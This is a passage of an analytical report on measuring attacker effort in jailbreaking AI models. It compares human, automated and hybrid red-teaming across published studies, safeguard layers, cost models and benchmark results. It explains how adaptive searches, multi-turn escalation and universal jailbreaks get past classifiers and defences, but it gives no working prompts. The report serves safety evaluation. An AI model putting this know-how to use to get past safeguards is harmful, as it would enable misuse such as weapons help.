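# Measuring attacker effort when people and automated tools jailbreak AI models together

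## What a jailbreak attempt costs the attacker

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Safeguards are all the measures a developer puts around the model to prevent dangerous help. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test safeguards by deliberately attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. Most of them publish a success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that worked.

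A success rate gives little indication of who could repeat an attack. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the UK government's testers broke the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the expert time they needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. If every system breaks eventually, the useful measure is how much effort the attacker needs to break it.

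### The layers, and what the attacker sees of them

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary but realistic service that uses classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. An input classifier reads each request first. If it flags the request, the service rejects it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and can still block the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Anthropic in which the output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so the service can stop a reply partway through.

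The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats refusal training and detection by classifiers as separate kinds of mitigation. An attacker facing both may need one trick to get past the model's refusals and a different one to get past the classifier.

Attackers also risk losing their accounts. In the service Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in serious enough cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to return under another name. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists similar measures in a live product, along with monitoring that summarises many interactions to find patterns no single message would show. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes "access safeguards", which are barriers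 to entry, from "system safeguards", which stop someone who already has access. It adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. For example, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

How fast attackers learn depends on what they see after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how any small change to the input would shift the output. At the next level, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, including the scores it gave to each possible word. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text.

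A classifier can give an attacker very little feedback. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports an automated attack on two of the best-defended commercial systems, notes that the attacker typically learns only whether each attempt was blocked. When a strong classifier blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell whether a small change made the attempt better or worse. Account monitoring may give no sign until the account is suspended.

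Published tests cover these layers unevenly. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, notes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, which includes access controls and post-deployment monitoring. An effort figure from such a test measures how hard it is to get past the inner layers with the outer one switched off.

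### What counts as success

Attack success rate, the standard statistic, commonly means either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten forbidden questions a hundred times and gets exactly one harmful answer to each. The success rate is 1 per cent per attempt, but 100 per cent per question if one harmful answer in a hundred tries counts as success.

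Counting jailbreaks also requires deciding which answers are harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit FAR.AI, counted a reply as a jailbreak only if three automated graders agreed that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful specifics. On 600 replies that people had labelled, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. The benchmark's counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

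A single harmful answer is usually not worth much, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice will have questions at most of them. This is why there is interest in universal jailbreaks, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares a universal jailbreak to "a reusable key". Sharma and colleagues give three reasons to worry about it more than about an isolated success. It works reliably, which matters to people who cannot check the science themselves. It covers the many questions that a complicated process raises. It also draws out specific, detailed instructions, where a partial success might yield only general knowledge.

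An attacker relying on one-off successes has to start the search again for every question, while an attacker with a universal jailbreak searches only once. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a recent and extreme case. The model gave harmful help on 0.3 per cent of requests when asked directly, and on up to 99.4 per cent when the attacker used the same short piece of text every time. After the first success, each further answer took the attacker about as much effort as asking an ordinary question.

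Studies define "universal" jailbreaks differently. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests. Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers ten questions and looked for answers to all ten, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Clymer and colleagues' definition is stricter still, since the jailbreak must produce the same response that unrestricted access would. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies can't be compared without first checking how each study defines the term.

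In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence it faces, whereas in a static test the evaluator replays a fixed list of attacks that worked on some earlier model. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. One of the twelve, Spotlighting, protects against prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf. Spotlighting held the success rate of a benchmark's stock attacks to as little as 1 per cent, but an automated search tuned to the defence raised the rate above 95 per cent.

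That result casts doubt on static testing, but it doesn't measure attacker effort. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break.

### What the attacker spends

Working time is the most obvious resource an attacker uses. The AI Security Institute found that the time an expert needed rose fortyfold from one model to another. Attackers get more done in an hour if they are skilled or know the defence, either from published papers or from long practice against similar systems. They also use queries, the inputs they send to the target. A person typing might manage a few hundred in a day, whereas GCG, a well-known early optimizer, uses 256,000 (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short string of text, according to Nasr and colleagues. Some attacks also require the attacker's own computing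 power, for instance to train a model that writes the attacks.

Money can buy much of what a jailbreak attempt requires, including other people's time. It also limits who can take part. For example, the novice whom Clymer and colleagues worry about has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Testers' accounts are often exempt from bans, so it is easy to overlook the effort of replacing a banned account. An ordinary attacker who triggers thousands of blocks will probably lose the account and need another. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this effort in hours. One red team attacks the safeguards without being banned, while a second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Each time a member of the first team does something that would have earned a ban, the evaluator adds the second team's time to that person's total.

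That conversion works because attackers can substitute one resource for another, and Timm and colleagues' benchmark happens to show how many queries skill can replace. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks, and one experienced red-teamer used judgement to combine them into another 500. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random candidates (about one in 56) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 231 of the expert's (nearly one in two). The first screening round used 40 test requests per candidate. At that rate, an attacker drawing at random would send roughly 2,200 queries before expecting to have tried a universal attack, while an attacker with the expert's list would send fewer than 90, a difference of some 2,100 queries.

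Automation can also replace human time. The AI Security Institute's automated attack used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers. A person typing one query every thirty seconds would need 5,500 hours to type that many.

### Building the tool and running it

The same attack cost about $330 to run against one of the best-defended systems of the time, but it had taken months of research to develop. The Institute says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, with the inventors helping. The $330 is only the running cost, which is what it takes to use an existing tool against one target. It leaves out the months of development cost, which is what it takes to invent and build the tool.

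The two behave differently as the number of targets grows. If development costs *D* and each run costs *R*, then attacking *n* targets costs

$$D + nR,$$

or *D*/*n* + *R* apiece. Take an invented figure of $60,000 for the months of research. The first target then costs $60,330. Spread over a hundred targets, the average falls to $930, provided the tool works on all of them without changes, which is a large assumption. And for somebody who gets the finished tool for nothing, *D* is zero from the start. The Institute held back its code and some details of the algorithm, and the effect is to keep *D* high for everyone else.

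Many published figures cover only the cost of running an attack, not of developing it. Timm and colleagues state that their dollar estimates, which range from $58 for the weakest model to a lower bound of more than $14,000 for the two strongest, assume an attacker who already has their toolkit. Reported times can also leave out development. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies mentions a model that the Institute's red team broke in about ten minutes, using a public attack that others had developed and the team already knew.

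### Three kinds of attacker

Most of the evidence on effort concerns one of three kinds of attacker. The first is a person working by hand, who writes an input, reads the reply and tries something else. The second is an automated search program that runs without human intervention. It generates many candidate attacks, tests them and keeps or improves the best. The third is a hybrid attacker, a person or team that directs automated search and contributes ideas, choices or corrections as it runs.

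Nasr and colleagues argue that attacks in computer security normally combine people and automated tools, with most of the new ideas coming from people. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, cheap algorithms beat defences far more reliably than any human could, and many researchers expected the same when they moved on to language models. Nasr and colleagues say this mostly hasn't happened, and describe the automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and "routinely outperformed by expert humans".

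The boundaries between these types aren't sharp. The AI Security Institute calls its attack fully automated, and the search against the classifier was automated. But the team used a simple jailbreak that a person had found to get past the refusals of the model behind the classifier, so under a strict definition the whole attack could be classed as hybrid.

Benchmarks tend to use automated search running alone because it takes the fewest resources to test and is the easiest attacker to repeat identically on every model. If the search succeeds, a hybrid attacker with the same tool can do at least as well, because the person can just let it run. But a failed search doesn't show that a hybrid attacker would also fail, since the person may supply an idea that the program had no way of reaching.

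There is also no fixed multiplier for an expert's advantage over automation. In Timm and colleagues' test, the expert was about 26 times as productive per candidate as random assembly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 12 times as productive against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those zeros don't show that human judgement adds nothing against a good enough defence, because the expert chose from the same 67 components as the program, did not tailor the choices to any one model, and could not revise an attack after seeing it fail. A hybrid attacker would not have these limits.

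## People and automated search tested on the same targets

Benchmarks that run only automated attacks understate what human attackers can do if people can find attacks that the programs miss. The direct way to check is to test both on the same targets. Few researchers have done this, partly because skilled people are expensive. The best-known attempt is by Nasr and colleagues, who ran automated attacks on twelve defences and held a public competition in which people attacked some of the same defences.

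### What fixed test sets missed

Three of the twelve defences add instructions to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen for attacks. The other two hide a check from the attacker. Data Sentinel, for instance, instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key.

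Developers had mostly run static tests on such defences, or used general-purpose optimizers on small budgets without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers information about the defences. They trained one attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inputs that worked, and let it read the methods section of the paper describing the defence. When the defence was a detector, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, so even a blocked attempt indicated whether the search was getting closer to evading detection.

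The adaptive search raised attack success rates steeply. MetaSecAlign, one of the retrained models, had failed against only 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The adaptive search raised that to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time.

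Results against one defence, MELON, give a rough measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how the defence works. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without this information, and 95 per cent of the time once the researchers supplied a full description.

Fixed attacks can be uninformative even on a model with no added defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded against the same model in 75 per cent of scenarios. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have received a perfect score against the standard attack.

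The search didn't need an enormous number of queries either. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. A few dozen tries by an attacker that revised its approach would have exposed most of these defences. (Each try did involve a powerful language model writing the candidate, so a query here costs more than a query from a simpler program.)

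Some of the defences helped. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent, and PIGuard cut it to 49 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close that gap. PIGuard also made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without the detector and 39 per cent with it.

### The competition and the 29 shared scenarios

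More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Each challenge paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with a goal for the attacker. Participants submitted the text they wanted to plant and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place.

The automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each, and broke 20 of them (69 per cent). The participants together broke all 29 (100 per cent), counting a scenario as broken if at least one person succeeded. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

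Together, the human participants found a working attack in all 29 scenarios, including the nine where the automated search found none. A developer who had relied on that search would have wrongly judged those nine safe. This is true regardless of how many people took part or how long they spent, because one working attack is enough to show that a system can fail.

Nasr and colleagues say that competitors beat every challenge, but the published figures show that 0.0 per cent of submissions succeeded for three combinations of model and defence. Both can be true if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded for each of these combinations, since the rate would then round to 0.0.

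### A crowd against a single run

The 100 per cent figure says much less about how good people are. If a single participant broke a scenario, the whole crowd got the credit, whereas the search had one run at each scenario with no restarts. Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of breaking a scenario, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

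A crowd can get a perfect score even if each member is very weak. If 100 people each succeed 5 per cent of the time, the chance that they all fail on a scenario is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the group succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. The group would have an 84 per cent chance of breaking all 29 scenarios, even though a typical member would break only one or two.

People who know the same tricks tend to fail in the same places, so real competitors aren't fully independent, and a real crowd gains less from its size than the formula predicts. But this crowd may have been larger than 100. Nasr and colleagues say only that usually fewer than 500 people attempted each scenario.

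The same arithmetic applies to the automated search. If each run had an independent 69 per cent chance of breaking each scenario, two runs would break about 90 per cent of them and three runs about 97 per cent. But the search might never be able to break the nine remaining scenarios, and then restarting it would not raise its total above 69 per cent. The researchers saw large differences between runs and think restarts would help considerably, so the result would fall somewhere between these extremes. Finding out how much of the 31-point gap would remain requires running the search several times.

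Comparing query counts has the same problem, because the paper counts each person's queries separately. It describes people as more query-efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But if 300 people send 50 queries each, the target receives 15,000, nearly 19 times as many as the search could send.

The fairest comparison available is between the automated search and the three people who attempted every scenario. The best of the three beat the search by six percentage points, or about two scenarios, which could easily be luck. Using only the best person's result also favors the human side, since the search would have ranked second among the four. These three people were probably more persistent than the average entrant. Even they spread their effort unevenly, and the researchers say that a reliable comparison would have required the same number of attempts on each scenario.

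People who had already succeeded on a challenge kept submitting to shorten their entries, because a success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text and the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200. This makes the success rate per submission a poor measure of difficulty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but a different mix of people and repeat submissions could produce the same difference.

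Competitors also had to meet a stricter standard than the search, which makes their result more impressive. They scored only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and still finished the user's task, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

All 29 scenarios were prompt injections. An attack succeeded if the agent took some action, such as sending an email, and software could usually check whether it had. With a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer would help the attacker. The study tested defences against jailbreaks, such as Circuit Breakers, only against automated attacks, so Nasr and colleagues did not compare people and programs on jailbreaks.

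### Fewer people, with more time

A later experiment used seven experts instead of the crowd. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that converts untrusted text into images, and also measured how well attacks worked on ordinary text. The experts spent 144 hours attacking AgentDojo's banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000.

On ordinary text, the experts' attacks broke 97.6 per cent of 42 tasks against Claude Haiku 4.5, while an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning managed 5.6 per cent. The real gap is probably smaller. The human figure counts a task as broken if any of 386 attacks worked on it, the automated figure covers a different set of tasks, and the automated attacker could change only a short string inside a fixed template.

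The result looked very different with GPT-5.4 mini, where the seven experts' attacks broke 47.6 per cent of the tasks. Adding the attacks found by two automated methods raised the total to 83.3 per cent on nearly the same tasks, so there were more than a third of the tasks that only the automated methods broke. A benchmark that relied on these experts alone would have underrated the automated methods.

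### Human attackers or longer conversations

The claim that automated tests underestimate human jailbreakers comes largely from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks had a single turn of one message and one reply.

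| Defence | People, several turns | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues report that people succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated attack. In their figures, this is true only of LAT and CYGNET, and only if each automated attack is counted separately. People stayed well below 70 per cent against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' tests, which may have used different settings, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human result.

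Pooling several people's attempts can't explain these gaps. At most three people tried each request, and a second or third person tried only if an earlier attempt was partly successful or a reviewer rejected it. The last column of the table also pools the automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked.

However, Li and colleagues changed two things at once by using attackers who were human and had several turns. Over several turns, an attacker can establish an innocent context and approach the harmful request gradually, which a model trained mostly on short exchanges may handle badly. Nearly 92 per cent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench used more than one turn, but the attackers had that choice, so the figure doesn't show that they would have failed with one message. Separating the two effects would require testing people limited to one turn and programs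 allowed several.

Later researchers tested automated attacks that ran over several turns. The attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86 per cent of the time with five turns and 35 per cent with one. No person steered it, so a longer conversation can produce a large gain without human help. Part of that gain may come from extra tries, because five turns allow five queries. The models and defences differ from those in the 2024 study, so subtracting one result from the other would not measure the human contribution.

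*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by giving five automated multi-turn attacks the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. Some attacks then lost much of their apparent advantage. The ranking also changed with the choice of grader. Unequal limits are common. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings.

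*MT-JailBench* swapped parts between attacks and found that the component that writes the messages affected success more than any other, including the rules for revising a failed message and for deciding when to restart. Combining the best parts of two attacks produced one that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Automated multi-turn attacks had therefore improved considerably since 2024, when Li and colleagues had few such programs to choose from. The benchmark has no human attackers, though, so it can't show whether a person would do better with the same number of turns.

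In the 2024 results, automated single-turn scores were a poor guide to how well a defence would hold up against people. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong under the pooled automated attacks, at 8.3 and 10.0 per cent, but they were 24 percentage points apart against people.

Li and colleagues also attacked a model that had gone through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. They stopped after 240 hours of work on 43 biology questions, an average of more than five and a half hours per question. The red-teamers beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and warn that an analysis with equal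 costs might give a different result.

### Tests in which automation did better

When individuals choose their own methods, those who automate often do better. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site where people try to extract secrets from protected models or get round their restrictions. They scored each user on each challenge separately. Users solved 47.6 per cent of the challenges they attempted by hand, 76.9 per cent of those they attempted with automation alone, and 63.1 per cent of those they attempted with both.

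Those percentages are hard to interpret because users weren't assigned to methods at random. People who can write an attack program are probably already more skilled. Someone who gets stuck by hand and then writes a script counts as having used both methods, so that group may contain many of the harder cases. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Successful manual attacks were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't automate challenges they can solve by hand in a couple of minutes.

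GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer, has the largest reported lead of any program over people. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. According to the website gmagazine, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent of the same scenarios. The data company Appen cautions against treating this as a general ranking, because the test covers one set of predefined scenarios and OpenAI has not released the attacks or the graders. The training run is also a development cost that no human competitor could match. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the advantage people had in 2024 and 2025 holds against the best automated attackers of 2026.

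People have broken systems that survived fixed test sets and adaptive searches, so a system that passes an automated test may still be vulnerable to a human attacker. Benchmarks therefore underestimate people in a way that unequal budgets can't explain. It is still unknown whether people are better attackers given the same number of attempts or the same money, because every large gap in these experiments, in either direction, comes from a comparison where the two sides had different resources.

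## How a person and an automated tool combine

Developers have most reason to worry about attackers who use both manual work and automated tools, but comparisons of people with programs leave these attackers out. How much an attacker gains from combining the two depends on how they divide the work between person and program, and on whether the person's time costs less than the computing it saves.

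An attack involves five jobs: choosing where to look (including the goal and what would count as success), proposing candidate attacks, testing them on the target, judging the replies, and deciding whether to carry on, change direction or stop. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a testing system around a similar list. Its AI tools suggest attacks, flag bad replies and draft reports, and a person approves or changes each result. Only people read the replies to decide the next move, and only people decide which findings matter. The researchers settled on this split after 15 meetings with three industry practitioners, and they present it as one workable arrangement among several.

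### Who does which job well

Choosing where to search is still mostly human work. Even GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, trained in scenarios that the company built, each specifying what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. If people choose poorly, a program will search the wrong place until its budget runs out.

People used to have a clear lead over automated tools in proposing new kinds of attack, but that lead has narrowed. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described automated red-teamers as often repeating known strategies or producing new attacks that didn't work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still calls manual work critical for finding new attacks. But according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an early version of the program found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 per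 cent of the time.

Programs are clearly suited to testing. Mulla and colleagues describe an automated session on Crucible, the practice site whose logs they analysed, that failed 613 times before it succeeded. They think a person would have abandoned that approach after a few dozen failures. On a different challenge, a person working by hand succeeded on the twelfth try by presenting the request as something else. Mulla and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

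It is harder to decide whether a person or a program should do the judging. A person can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, but a program that judges badly misdirects the rest of the search. The graders in FAR.AI's leaderboard test missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks. If such misses are random, a search that stops at the first success it recognises will run about 31 per cent longer than necessary. False alarms are worse for an attacker who can't check the answers, because the search stops at an attack that doesn't work.

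Human judges make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues found 84 replies on which their graders and the human labellers disagreed, and had reviewers label them again without seeing either verdict. The reviewers sided with the graders on 18 of them.

When a candidate attack fails, a program can revise it, but a person can also notice that the whole approach is wrong and change direction. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that tools built for scale depend on broad strategies chosen in advance, and that people are needed to adapt to a particular system. Their evidence comes mostly from content moderation on social media, where automated filters have removed harmless posts and missed dangerous ones. The argument applies less well to a program like GPT-Red, which reads each reply and adjusts. A person probably adds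 most when the attack needs a move the program's designers didn't allow for, such as attacking a different part of the system.

### Giving people a tool

The clearest evidence on timing concerns a much simpler target. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block sentences in which a story character gets hurt, a harmless stand-in for dangerous output. They paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and some of the time gave them a tool that suggested edits and highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score.

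Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the classifier on earlier attacks, and the averages rose to 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. The tool therefore cut the time by 35 per cent before the retraining and 41 per cent after it, although the retraining data included attacks that people had made with the tool. Still, contractors with the tool took longer to beat the retrained classifier than contractors without it had taken to beat the original.

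The time saved may differ on commercial systems. The contractors could see the classifier's score and watch it fall as they edited, whereas someone attacking a commercial classifier usually learns only whether it blocked the attempt. The estimate of 44 minutes is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

Park and colleagues measured success instead of time. They asked 71 students, most with no red-teaming experience, to make a shopping assistant fail, for instance by giving unsafe product advice. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half had the help first. With AI help, the average student's success rate per attempt rose from 4.0 per cent to 14.2 per cent, but 35 of the 71 never succeeded under either condition.

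The tool raised the average number of attack strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But as a group, the students had already tried every strategy on the researchers' list without help. A suggestion tool may therefore help a lone novice much more than it helps a crowd, because people in a crowd already try different strategies.

The tool's suggestions also affected what the students wrote themselves. The students' own attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time without the tool and 12.9 per cent of the time when it was available. The tool's suggestions succeeded 19.1 per cent of the time, though the difference from 12.9 per cent could be due to chance. Park and colleagues think the students may have learned from the examples, which fits what several of them said. Six other students, however, said their own attempts started to copy the style of the suggestions. This is a disadvantage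 for a hybrid attacker, because the person is there partly to think of things the program wouldn't.

The approval step worked less well than intended. The tool that judged replies flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. Yet the study counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks. The tool may have used a looser standard than the study did, or it may have raised many false alarms, as some students complained. Students also submitted 150 of 160 machine-drafted reports unchanged. Having a person approve each verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the person judged it, though professionals might check more carefully than these students, who had 12 minutes and no stake in the result.

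Professional red-teamers seem warier of automated tools. Of the 15 interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on the tools then available.

### Mixed methods in the Crucible logs

In the Crucible logs, users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it more often than those who worked only by hand, but less often than those who only automated (63.1 against 76.9 per cent). This appears to be evidence against combining the two approaches, but the groups are uneven in size. Only 347 user-challenge pairs involved any automation, of which 160 were purely automated and 187 mixed.

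"Mixed" here covers anyone who had at least one manual session and one automated session on the same challenge, in any order. A person who tried a challenge by hand for two minutes and then left a script running counts the same as a person who studied each batch of results and redirected the search. The logs contain sessions of the second kind, with bursts of automated requests between slower manual ones, but the success rate combines both kinds.

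The way the researchers sorted sessions also made some of the results more likely. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious cases. Under the starting rule, a script that succeeds on its fifth request counts as manual, which helps explain why manual successes look so quick. Someone who gives up after five tries also counts as manual, which lowers the manual success rate.

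The value of automation varies greatly between challenges. On one called deeptweak, none of the roughly 17 people who worked only by hand succeeded, while nine of the roughly 16 who used automation did. On brig1, one of the hardest, 6 per cent of those who used automation succeeded, compared with 4 per cent of those who didn't. The timing results are even less consistent. On one challenge involving systematic searching, which Mulla and colleagues name as a strength of automation, people working by hand finished in 3.9 minutes, while the automated attackers took 25.8.

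Mulla and colleagues conclude that the best approach is for a person to find a promising line of attack and a program to explore variations on it. This is plausible, but the logs can't confirm it because they don't record whether a person or a program was directing each part of an attack.

### Expert choices against random ones

FAR.AI's July 2026 test isolates one human contribution much better, because the expert and the program combined the same 67 components and differed only in how they did it. The expert's 500 candidates consistently included components with a good record and left out those that seemed likely to fail, while the program generated 1,000 candidates by combining components at random. Both sets covered 23 basic attack strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't devote all 500 candidates to a favourite strategy.

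Testing all 1,500 candidates on every harmful request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used a three-stage filter. They scored each candidate separately for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

1. The candidate faced eight requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. Survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
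3. The remaining candidates faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75 per cent counted as universal.

The opening stage takes little effort to run and rejects few good candidates. A candidate with a true success rate of 75 per cent across requests has about a 3 per cent chance of failing it.

The graders' errors matter more. If they missed 23.6 per cent of successes on every kind of reply, a candidate attack would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The misses probably cluster in borderline replies, so the true threshold should lie somewhere between 75 and 98 per cent. The filter was therefore strict and probably excluded some attacks that deserved to count as universal.

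| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Expert's advantage per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about 12-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about 26-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none measurable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none measurable |

The expert had half as many candidates, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage by half. On Grok 4.5, the count rose sixfold, from 63 to 385, while the rate per candidate rose twelvefold.

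Better graders could change that ratio, and the twelvefold figure may be somewhat too high. The expert's rate on Grok 4.5 was already 77 per cent, so it could rise by less than a third, while the random rate could rise many times over.

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses or exploited the same ones more efficiently. For the two models that failed, they ranked the ten combinations of model and domain by average success rate under each method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that expert guidance "amplifies the weaknesses random search already surfaces rather than finding new ones".

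That reading is fair for this test, but the design made the result likely because the expert had no components that the program lacked and had to cover the same strategies. The correlation also compares averages across domains, so it would be high even for two quite different attacks that worked best in the same domains. Part of the correlation may also reflect that Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both methods. The result gives little evidence about whether a person free to invent attacks would find a new weakness. It does suggest a low-effort way to plan the work, by running the random search first and sending the expert wherever the search had most success.

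A second limit is that all 500 expert candidates came from one person. The published margins of error account for chance in which candidates were drawn, but not for differences between red-teamers. Nasr and colleagues note that competition entrants range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, so another person could have produced a very different multiple.

The rules also kept the expert from adapting to the target, so the test measured human skill only at proposing candidates, one of the five jobs in an attack. It excluded adaptive automated methods too, because of their cost.

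This is the main reason to be careful with the zero success counts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose random assembly succeeds against one of them once in 10,000 candidates, and the expert succeeds 26 times as often. A set of 500 expert candidates would then contain 1.3 successes on average, but would still have about a 27 per cent chance of containing none. An expert allowed to learn from each failure might do better, but this test couldn't detect that.

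### When the person's time pays for itself

A 26-fold improvement sounds decisive, but it may not save much if the program's attempts were cheap to begin with. Counting attempts won't settle the matter. As Nasr and colleagues note, a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. Dollars are a better common unit. A simple model of the cost of one working jailbreak is

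$$C = D + hw + \frac{c}{p},$$

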